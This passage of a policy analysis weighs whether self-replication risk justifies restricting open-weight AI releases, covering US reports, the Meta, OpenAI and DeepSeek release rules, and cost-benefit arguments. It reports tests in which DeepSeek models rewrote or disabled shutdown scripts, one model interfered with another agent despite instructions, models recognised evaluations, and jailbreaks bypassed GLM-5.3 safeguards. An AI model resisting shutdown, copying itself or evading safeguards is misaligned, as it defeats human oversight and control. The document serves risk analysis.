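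CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* responds to this draft and is about AI sovereignty, a country's ability to rely on AI that no foreign power can take away. From that point of view, the danger is having too few open weights. Lawfare published a related warning that compares Chinese open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that some poorer countries came to depend on. The pursuit of sovereignty conflicts with limiting self-replication risk, because a government that wants independence values a model that nobody can switch off, and the same property makes a replicating copy hard to stop.

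CNAS had dealt more directly with safety in June, in Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), which examined the national security risks of advanced Chinese AI. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), these were mainly military uses, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Remler wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as how easily an agent can be hijacked. The department could run an automated test of self-replication in that time, but it could not stop weights that were already online from spreading.

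### Congress and the disclosure plan

The House of Representatives had opened its own inquiry in April. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites American companies' growing use of Chinese models and the suspicion that the models' developers had copied American capabilities. In September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

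The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China followed on 20 November. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion replacing. The headings of the five findings cover how widely companies use the models, why they choose them, the copying of American capabilities, dependence on China, and risks that ordinary evaluations may miss. Self-replication and loss of control do not appear in any of the headings.

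The chairmen's strongest evidence is about hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model with a freely available hacking tool. A person directed those attacks, so they are evidence of misuse, not of AI acting alone. But the skills involved overlap with those an agent needs to break into a server and copy itself there.

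The committees made one group of recommendations, "Know What Is Running", to find Chinese models hidden inside other companies' products, but these recommendations might also help against self-replication. A company with an accurate list of the models on its machines has a better chance of noticing one that it did not install.

The administration was moving towards disclosure as well. In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) noted that the administration had not put any more Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, officials were considering a rule that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, including companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters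 story, describes the rule as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

Some members of Congress did worry about losing control of AI, but open weights were not their focus. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of advanced AI. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open models, supports the bill and explains why someone with this worry might leave open weights alone. The writer sees the main danger in AI systems that improve themselves until nobody can contain them, and argues that open models are not capable enough for that and their users lack the computing power, whereas the leading closed developers have both the models and the computing power.

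That order of priorities is reasonable, but it does not settle the question of self-replication, which takes far less computing power than self-improvement. A pause at the frontier would also not affect models that people have already downloaded.

By early December 2026 the federal government had still not restricted the publication of open weights, and no agency had announced a test for self-replication. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the latest promise to check an open model for loss of control before its release, in a policy it published on 3 December.

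## Release rules written by open-weight developers

No American or European authority has stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights because the model might copy itself, so developers still decide whether to release them. Meta's first release rules covered only misuse, and OpenAI published its open models in 2025 without reporting a replication test. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, by contrast, includes self-replication in a risk that can keep a model's weights private.

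### Meta and OpenAI

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, when it was still the leading American publisher of open weights. It listed the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, which involved cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and identified the abilities a model would need to cause them. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of these catastrophes. If a model would help significantly without going that far, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the first rule partly a test of marginal risk, since the rule would not apply to a model that only repeats what others offer.

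Meta's list included neither self-replication nor loss of control. The nearest scenario was an AI breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. A model that could do this would have the hardest skill that replication requires, and Meta's rules would have kept it private. But the servers in the tests by Air and colleagues had almost no defences, so an open model could match Qwen3.6-27B's results there and still fall far short of Meta's scenario.

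Meta, which also refused to sign the EU Code, replaced these rules in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control to the risks Meta assesses. Meta released the framework with Muse Spark and kept that model's weights private, so its leading model was no longer open when it began to assess this risk.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Under its Preparedness Framework, three kinds of ability could hold up a release: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. By then, OpenAI had moved self-replication to the research category, which does not affect release.

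In two of the three areas, biology and hacking, OpenAI followed its own 2024 recommendation to NTIA and tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in both areas. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level in both, and it added little to what other open models could do.

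OpenAI tested autonomy more narrowly. It measured how well the gpt-oss models handled software engineering and reproduced published AI research, which indicates whether they could speed up AI development. A model that does poorly at research may still be able to copy its files to a server and run them there. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one on a single data-centre processor, so copies of either could run on many machines.

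The Fudan group had already published a self-replication test that OpenAI could have used, and found that open models of similar size sometimes passed it. For biology and hacking, OpenAI had measured how much its release added to existing risk instead of assuming the amount. It did not do this for self-replication, though it could reasonably have argued that the Fudan result made its contribution small.

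### Red lines in China

Chinese institutions had warned about self-replication for some time before DeepSeek did. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines for AI. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This included creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

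Read literally, this red line forbids the ability to self-replicate, not only its use. The Fudan group used this reading when it announced in December 2024 that two open models had passed the "self-replicating red line". On that reading, eleven of the 32 systems in the group's later study also crossed it, and most of them used weights that anyone could download. If ordinary published models have already crossed the line, it is of little help in deciding whether to publish the next one.

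In the Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued in September 2024, a national standards committee also warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, issued a year later, put more emphasis on loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. Both versions are guidance and, like recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, mention the danger without making release depend on whether a model poses it.

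The safety organisation Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to a usable rule in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings that a model could cause a concrete threat. The analysis covers where a model runs, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities the harm requires. An agent able to copy itself might therefore cross a yellow line in a sealed laboratory but a red line on the open internet.

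The laboratory then applied the method to real models, including DeepSeek's. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in September 2025 that the laboratory had studied DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 and warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. Self-replication was still one of five areas assessed in the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. DeepSeek published a policy more than a year after the first of these warnings. According to DIGITIMES, Chinese companies tend to stay silent about risks because it is hard to win over regulators and investors with a model that has a reputation for danger.

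### What DeepSeek's policy covers

DeepSeek's 12-page document, a public summary of an internal policy, defines loss of control as a state in which humans can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the Beijing News, lists the behaviours that count as loss of control, which Liu's account does not. They include self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, the pursuit of power, and the creation of other AI systems.

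That wording is very close to that of the EU Code of Practice, and DeepSeek's list of four risks is also similar. Both lists include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's fourth risk is chemical and biological, and the Code's equivalent adds only radiological and nuclear dangers. DeepSeek was not among the Code's first signatories, but it seems to have borrowed from it.

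DeepSeek says a growing body of research shows that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm. It also says it will keep publishing weights, and 赵 reports that the company wants to manage the risks of release without treating openness itself as a risk.

For each of the four risks, DeepSeek's testers ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards would make the remaining risk acceptable. Liu illustrates the first two questions by distinguishing a model that can deceive but shows no inclination to from one that is inclined to deceive. This distinction is useful for unprompted escape but much less useful for deliberate launch, because a person then tells the model to replicate and the model needs only the ability.

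The testers must also turn off the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers when they examine any model intended for open release. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists this test only among the conditions for the middle tier. Both Liu and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe it as a requirement for every open-weight candidate. Their version makes more sense, because a downloaded model comes without the filters whatever its tier.

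Removing a model's filters before testing leaves its trained refusals in place, as they were in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, so the result could understate what a modified copy would do. OpenAI used a stronger test for biology and hacking, in which it altered the model itself, but it did not report testing the altered model for replication. DeepSeek has promised to test for loss of control, but published accounts of its policy do not mention altering the model first.

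### The three tiers

For each risk, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. It ignores overall rankings, so a model with ordinary hacking skills could still be in the top tier for loss of control.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
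| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, an unguarded test, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a safety margin that DeepSeek records internally |

A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after all safeguards with the level DeepSeek considers intolerable. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in the second version of the framework by Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. This excludes most safeguards that hosted services rely on and leaves measures such as training the model differently.

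According to 程, the company must also estimate the severity and likelihood of each harm, explain the uncertainty, and record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of the release. Recording the cumulative contribution addresses the objection by Bengio and colleagues that marginal risks build up over successive releases. Few other release rules require both contributions to be recorded.

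If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release in that form. It can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Removing the ability to self-replicate is difficult because it relies on skills that customers want from any agent. DeepSeek could also keep the model on its own servers, since it approves hosted access and open release separately.

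### One model through the tiers

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 makes a good test case because an outside organisation has measured it in every area the policy covers. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared it with an earlier version and three rivals: GLM 5.3 from Z.AI, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol. The assessment found that the DeepSeek model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and the best closed models in all areas, and that it had only a limited ability to replicate itself.

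Under the December policy, V4 Pro 0813 would therefore be an L1 model for every risk. DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary safety assessment, without a red-line analysis or a committee vote.

Suppose a successor gets much better at replication and at nothing else, and DeepSeek measures replication with the break-in test by Air and colleagues. In that test, the best open model left a working copy in 33 per cent of runs and the best closed model in 81 per cent. If the successor scored 50 per cent, it would be an L2 model for loss of control and an L1 model for everything else. Its release would then need the committee's approval, and the committee might ask the company to let a small group of researchers use the model before release.

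At 85 per cent the successor would be in L3, and DeepSeek would have to show a margin below its red line. One sensible red line would be the point where each copy makes an average of one new copy before someone deletes it, since above that the population grows despite removals. If the company's experts estimated 0.3 new copies per copy, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 0.8, the whole range would lie below the line. If the best estimate were still 0.3 but the range ran from 0.1 to 1.4, it would be hard to claim a safety margin. Published accounts of the policy give no rule for a range that crosses the line.

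A model's tier can also change without any change to the model itself. If a rival published an open model that scored 60 per cent while the committee was still considering the successor that scored 50, the successor would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, even though its copies would be just as hard to stop.

A reasonable argument for this is that a criminal who wanted to launch a replicating agent would choose the rival's model, so withholding DeepSeek's would achieve little. The argument is weaker for drift, which depends on how many people run a model carelessly as well as on how capable it is. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) cites a finding that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release, when it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens. A weaker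 model with that many users could drift more often than a stronger one that few people run.

The comparison with closed models similarly means that few of DeepSeek's models will reach L3, the top level, as long as open models trail closed ones. The company's strictest rule would apply mainly if DeepSeek caught up with the best American models in some area, and the threshold rises every time an American company improves its models.

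### Two shutdown tests

Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 drew attention mostly for finding that the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down. A month earlier, another Chinese group had published a very similar figure for a different DeepSeek model, and the two results are easy to confuse.

| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
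| Behaviour | Disabled software meant to shut it down | Rewrote shutdown scripts |
| Higher rate | 39%, after a warning that shutdown was imminent | 40%, without guardrails |
| Lower rate | 2%, when told to allow shutdown | 12%, with guardrails |

程 dates Concordia AI's report to 25 November, and the organisation published its English page on the 26th. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings.

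Concordia varied the protection around the model, and its 40 per cent figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the weights and runs them as released. Fangcun, whose results Reuters reported on 27 October, varied the instructions. Its model almost always allowed the shutdown when told to, which suggests that the behaviour came more from pursuing the task than from any fixed goal of surviving. Fangcun drew much the same conclusion. In another of its tests, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

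A careful operator can instruct an agent to allow shutdown. A small firm that has stopped paying attention to its agent may never have given it that instruction, and someone launching a replicating agent on purpose would leave it out.

Autonomous replication involves copying as well as resisting shutdown, and Concordia found the model weak at copying. A model that edits a script on its own machine is still on that machine, where its owner can cut the power. Concordia also warned that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test. The true rate of shutdown resistance could be higher, if the model behaved better because it suspected it was being watched, or lower, if it treated the scenario as a game.

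The result still casts some doubt on one of Concordia's own positions. Brian Tse, who is also an author of the assessment, and his colleagues had seen no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. In this test, the same model resisted shutdown more than three times as often without its guardrails as with them, and the guardrails do not come with the weights. Downloaders can add their own guardrails, and the model often recognised that it was being tested. Resisting shutdown in a test also does not amount to loss of control. But the result is the kind of evidence that Tse and colleagues said would make them reconsider.

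The shutdown result also exposes a weakness in DeepSeek's tiers, which are based on a model's capabilities relative to its rivals and don't account for its tendencies. V4 Pro 0813 would go through the least demanding tier with a 40 per cent rate of shutdown resistance. Testers would have to consider that tendency in the ordinary assessment, but the tier's rules would not send the case to the committee.

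### What DeepSeek decides for itself

DeepSeek chooses the rival models and the tests that determine the tier, and for self-replication that choice could decide the result. Qwen3.6-27B matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the break-in test but scored far below Claude Opus 4.6, so a model with the same score would look like a frontier model when compared with GPT-5.4 but an ordinary one when compared with Claude Opus 4.6. A test on a prepared machine, like the Fudan group's, might not separate the leading models, because most of them could pass it.

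DeepSeek also decides how much margin is enough. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full margin analyses. It does promise a statement with each model, which 程 says will include the risks covered, a summary of the test results, including any by outsiders, and the reasons for the release decision. A reader could learn from this statement that DeepSeek found a margin, but perhaps not its size or how the experts arrived at it.

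DeepSeek's own staff approve its releases. Its AI ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* notes that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, so their involvement is optional. DeepSeek has separated the teams that test models from the teams that release them, which should help testers report bad results, but this does not help much if the committee then weighs those results against a launch date.

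Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The concern also applies to Meta, OpenAI and signatories of the EU Code, though the signatories have to justify their decisions to the AI Office. DeepSeek's policy is stricter than Meta's and OpenAI's on self-replication specifically, since neither American company had made self-replication a reason to withhold the weights of a model it was about to publish.

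After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about its models and take complaints through a published contact. Its licence and terms of use cover all four risks. These measures would not stop a replicating agent, but outside reports may be the only way for the company to learn that one exists.

### Beijing's mixed signals

The Chinese government could overrule DeepSeek's decision to release or withhold a model's weights, and it has not settled on a policy. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. The phrase dates from a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed. Xi next stressed the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by calling for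 better measures against loss of control.

Chinese officials use "control" to mean more than keeping an AI system from escaping its operators, and the term can include the state's control over information. But Webster thinks the disasters AI safety researchers fear would certainly count as a loss of control too. DeepSeek's policy is consistent with both parts of the speech, since it keeps the commitment to open weights and adds a procedure for loss of control.

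Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk, because it can stop Chinese companies from publishing models. Open models also have considerable benefits for China, since they have brought its start-ups investment, staff and customers abroad, and they let other people supply the computing power that American chip controls make scarce there.

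Webster doubts that officials will restrict open weights for fear of dissidents, whom the state can already trace online, and thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely reason. Self-replication could therefore concern Beijing whatever officials think of loss of control, because an agent that breaks into servers to install copies of itself would look to its victims like any other attack. The export controls that China proposed in October would do little against such an agent, because they cover the deployment of restricted technology abroad, and a model published inside China could still spread between Chinese servers.

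## Whether an uncertain but irreversible risk justifies restricting release

NTIA, MIRI and the EU's legislators all recognised that nobody can recall published weights. They reached different conclusions about open release because they disagreed about how much evidence a government or developer needs before acting on a danger that may never arise.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for restraint. They thought open release had done more good than harm until then, but they expected some models in the near future to carry such extreme risks that developers should not publish them, "at least not initially". They were mainly worried about weapons and cyberattacks. They thought extreme harm might also come from "self-proliferation", in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere or obtains money and computing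 power without consent, but they called this risk "more speculative".

### What cannot be undone

A developer cannot correct or withdraw published weights, so evidence that arrives after release comes too late for that model. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal, because nobody knows where the points of no return lie. He rates the release of autonomous models "almost impossible" to reverse.

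This argument can conflate the permanence of the weights, of an outbreak and of the damage. Seger and colleagues are clearly right that published weights are permanent. An outbreak of replicating copies is less certain to be permanent, and less certain still to do permanent damage. Barnett himself accepts that some replicating systems might spread widely while still far from able to cause large-scale harm. People might tolerate such systems as they tolerate spam.

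One reply, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), compares self-proliferating agents to time bombs, which might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. Another, in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's 2024 work on rogue replication, is that copies better at hiding or earning money would crowd out the rest. Both replies describe how a nuisance could become a catastrophe, but they apply only to agents that can change themselves as well as copy themselves.

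Withholding a model can have irreversible effects too. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper, now thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. If a few companies or governments came to control all capable AI, that control might be as hard to reverse as a release. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for care with either choice, and it favours restriction only if the permanent harm from release is more likely or worse than the permanent harm from withholding.

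### Safeguards and the least careful user

Seger and colleagues report that deleting one line of code removed the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They also describe a method for producing strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. Researchers developed the method on two open models, and it also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so publishing one model can weaken the safeguards of others.

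Safeguards on more recent open models can still be bypassed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test on it.

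Weak safeguards still have some value. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models them as deterring casual misuse but removable by a sophisticated attacker. They would do little to stop someone from deliberately launching a self-replicating model, but they might reduce drift, because a careless firm has no reason to remove them.

The number of users matters as well, since a single launch might be enough to start an outbreak. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each download has an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attempted launch. The chance of at least one attempt from a month's downloads is then about 95 per cent:

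1 − (1 − 10^-6)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.95

If the chance of an attempt is one in a billion per download, the chance of at least one attempt falls to 0.3 per cent. A large number of users makes an attempt likely only if the chance per user is not extremely small, and nobody has measured that chance. Most attempts would probably fail. The same arithmetic applies to models already public, so it doesn't show how much one more release would add to the risk.

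### The demand for evidence

That last objection is the basis of the marginal-risk literature. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for judging the misuse risk of open models, and found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had not completed them. Their method does not always favour release, since in 2024 they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake intimate images of real people.

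The paper sets aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote, so its findings are not evidence that self-replication is harmless. But its six steps can be applied to the case of a criminal who launches a replicating agent.

| Step | Answer for a replicating agent | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A criminal runs an altered open model that breaks into servers and copies itself | Clear enough to test |
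| Existing risk | Ordinary worms, and agents built on models already public | Partly known |
| Existing defences | Software updates, intrusion detection, account closures | Known in general, little tested against such agents |
| Marginal risk | The new model's results compared with those of the best public model | Measurable in a laboratory |
| Ease of new defences | Identity checks, searches for unexpected models on servers | Mostly untested |
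| Uncertainty | Whether copies appear faster than people remove them | Unknown outside the laboratory |

A developer could therefore supply much of the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues want. The main gap is the rate of removal, which depends on the defenders as well as the model.

Supporters of restriction object to waiting for more evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. This is too strong if taken literally, because years of heavy use without a disaster are some evidence that the models in use are safe. But they are much weaker evidence about a model that can do something its predecessors could not. There would be no earlier open release to learn from when deciding whether to release the first open model able to sustain an outbreak. Any evidence available before that decision would have to come from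 testing the model itself or closed models with the same ability.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their framework. It does not cover risks that nobody has thought of, and it does not weigh a release's marginal risks against its marginal benefits. The second limit matters because some arguments for release measure risk at the margin but not benefit. If an equally good open model is already available, a new one adds little risk but also little benefit, so it would be inconsistent to discount only the risk.

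### Money, processors and shutdown

A replicating model also has to pay for its computing power or steal it. Kapoor and colleagues put the price of renting one data-centre processor at $1.80 an hour in early 2024. At that price, a copy that needed one processor would cost about $1,300 a month to run. If it created one new copy each month and paid for that copy's first month, the total would be about $2,600 a month, before fees and failed attempts. A model that needed eight processors would have to earn more than $20,000 a month to replicate at that rate.

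The cost makes slow, legal growth difficult for an agent with few skills, especially a large one. It is less of an obstacle for an agent that is good at fraud, and it doesn't hinder one that steals its processors. Qu and colleagues note that a hosting company can still shut down an agent that pays for its hosting.

The best reason to expect an outbreak to fail is therefore that hosting companies could shut it down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. It suggests strong identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites, all of which a rogue agent might need. But it warns that finding the machines running such an agent could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

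Removal also has to continue after the first success. Suppose authorities delete 99 per cent of 10,000 copies and then stop looking. If the remaining 100 double every month, there will be 10,000 again in under seven months. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* about an AI that actively resists. Authorities might contain it by cutting off data centres, networks or power, but dormant copies on scattered devices could restart it once the authorities relaxed those measures. He therefore treats containing an AI and eliminating it as separate tasks.

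Officials might also struggle to identify what they are fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a research exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible. A replicating agent launched by a criminal might at first look the same as one that nobody controlled, but arresting someone could help only in the first case.

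The most drastic responses could do more harm than a mild outbreak. Barnett cites a RAND study of shutting down the global internet, or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, and doubts that even these measures would be certain to work. No government would consider them against a few hundred copies of a mediocre model. Ordinary action by hosting companies is a good answer to the fear of an unstoppable outbreak when open models need data-centre processors, but it will be a much weaker answer if capable models come to run on household devices.

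### Defenders with capable models

Supporters of open weights, including the signatories of the industry letter of July 2026, argue that release also strengthens defence. Nvidia argued in a blog post, reported in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), that defenders are constrained when speed matters most if they cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the processors that run open models, while Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, notes that the leading closed developers would gain most from a crackdown.

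The letter opens by comparing open weights to open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. Seger and colleagues had already disputed this comparison, arguing that flaws in a model are hard to fix and that users may never install the corrected version. This is a good objection when the flaw is in the model. But a replicating agent spreads through flaws in ordinary servers, and Nvidia's argument is stronger there because defenders can find and repair those flaws with a capable model's help.

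How much release helps defenders depends on what they and attackers could get without it. Commey assumes, for illustration, that under restricted access a sophisticated adversary would need about 1.05 years on average to obtain an equivalent model by other means, and a typical defender about 1.43 years. A group gains from release only if it would otherwise still lack the model. If the two groups find the model equally useful, the extra capability after one year is:

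- sophisticated adversaries: e^-0.95 ≈ 0.39
- defenders: e^-0.70 ≈ 0.50

Release would then add more to the defenders' capability than to the adversaries'. But small-time criminals with no other source of that capability would gain almost all of it. These criminals may matter more here than in other kinds of cybercrime, because a replicating agent needs only one person to launch it.

Defenders also benefit from better tools only if they use them. A bank with a security team may close its weak points within days, while the owner of an abandoned server does nothing. An agent looking for a host would choose the abandoned server, so more capable defenders would slow an outbreak but might not end it.

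Defenders may not need published weights either. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and according to Fasano and colleagues they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the company chose who took part, and smaller organisations cannot count on being chosen. Anyone can use open weights, which is an advantage for defence but also the reason their release is a concern.

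### One country acting alone

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes, so an American ban on publication would leave them available. As Commey points out, withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable one. Even without foreign releases, secrecy becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from at least $4.6 million in June 2020 to $450,000 by September 2022.

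Even a short delay can be useful, though the futility argument is a good reason not to expect permanent protection from one country's restrictions. GLM-5.3, which has hacking skills similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, came out within five months of the closed model's announcement. In the meantime, defenders had found 10,000 vulnerabilities, and each one they repaired left a replicating agent with one fewer way in.

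China's support for open release also has limits. Webster notes that its 2023 rules on generative AI call for "equal emphasis on development and security". Both countries would have an interest in stopping an agent that attacked servers indiscriminately.

Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He is discussing limits on training, which are hard to verify because a government could hide a data centre. A promise not to publish certain weights would be much easier to check, since publication is visible to everyone. The difficulty would be leaks and theft, which either government could plausibly blame on someone else.

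### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer can publish a model now, in a year, or never. All the figures here are invented and cover the next five years.

- If the developer publishes now, the probability of a self-sustaining outbreak from any model is 1 per cent.
- This release accounts for 5 per cent of that risk.
- An outbreak would cost $500 billion.
- The benefit is $2 billion if the developer publishes now, $1.5 billion if it waits a year, and nothing if it never publishes.
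- Waiting a year removes 60 per cent of the risk due to this release, because hosting companies and network owners use the time to prepare.

The expected loss from publishing now is 0.01 × 0.05 × $500 billion, or $250 million, which leaves a net benefit of $1.75 billion. Waiting cuts the expected loss to $100 million but lowers the net benefit to $1.4 billion, so the developer should publish now. The table shows the net benefit, in billions of dollars, under other assumptions.

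| Assumptions | Publish now | Wait a year | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | **1.75** | 1.40 | 0 |
| Release accounts for 20% of the risk | 1.00 | **1.10** | 0 |
| Release accounts for 20%, but waiting removes only a tenth of it | **1.00** | 0.60 | 0 |
| Outbreak costs $5 trillion | −0.50 | **0.50** | 0 |
| Outbreak costs $10 trillion | −3.00 | −0.50 | **0** |

The probability, the share and the loss are multiplied together, so an error in any one of them changes the product by the same factor. If the other figures stay the same, waiting becomes the better choice once the product exceeds about $833 million, or 3.3 times its starting value. A good-faith estimate of the probability of an outbreak could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 3.3.

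The opposing arguments concern different quantities. Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence about the share of the risk attributable to release. People who trust hosting companies estimate a lower probability and a smaller loss. Those who argue that release helps defence see more benefit in publishing now, while those who consider restriction futile give lower estimates of both the share and the value of waiting. Those who fear catastrophe mostly assume a much larger loss.

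The example so far leaves out what the developer might learn by waiting. Suppose the 1 per cent comes from a 10 per cent chance that the model can sustain an outbreak, and a 10 per cent chance of one happening if it can. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal whether it can, and that the delay has no other benefit. The developer would then publish in the 90 per cent of cases where the model cannot sustain an outbreak, and withhold it otherwise. Waiting would therefore be worth 0.9 × $1.5 billion, or $1.35 billion.

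If an outbreak would cost $5 trillion, publishing now has an expected value of minus $0.5 billion, and waiting to learn is far better. At a cost of $500 billion, publishing now has an expected value of $1.75 billion and is still the better choice. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay when the possible loss is large enough and the delay will produce useful information. If tests cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, as MIRI feared, waiting loses much of its value.

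A case for restricting only open release needs some estimate of how much release adds to the probability of an outbreak. Someone who believes that an outbreak could end in human extinction may refuse to put any finite figure on the loss, in which case even a tiny probability would rule out release. The same reasoning would also rule out training most powerful closed models, which might escape or be stolen.

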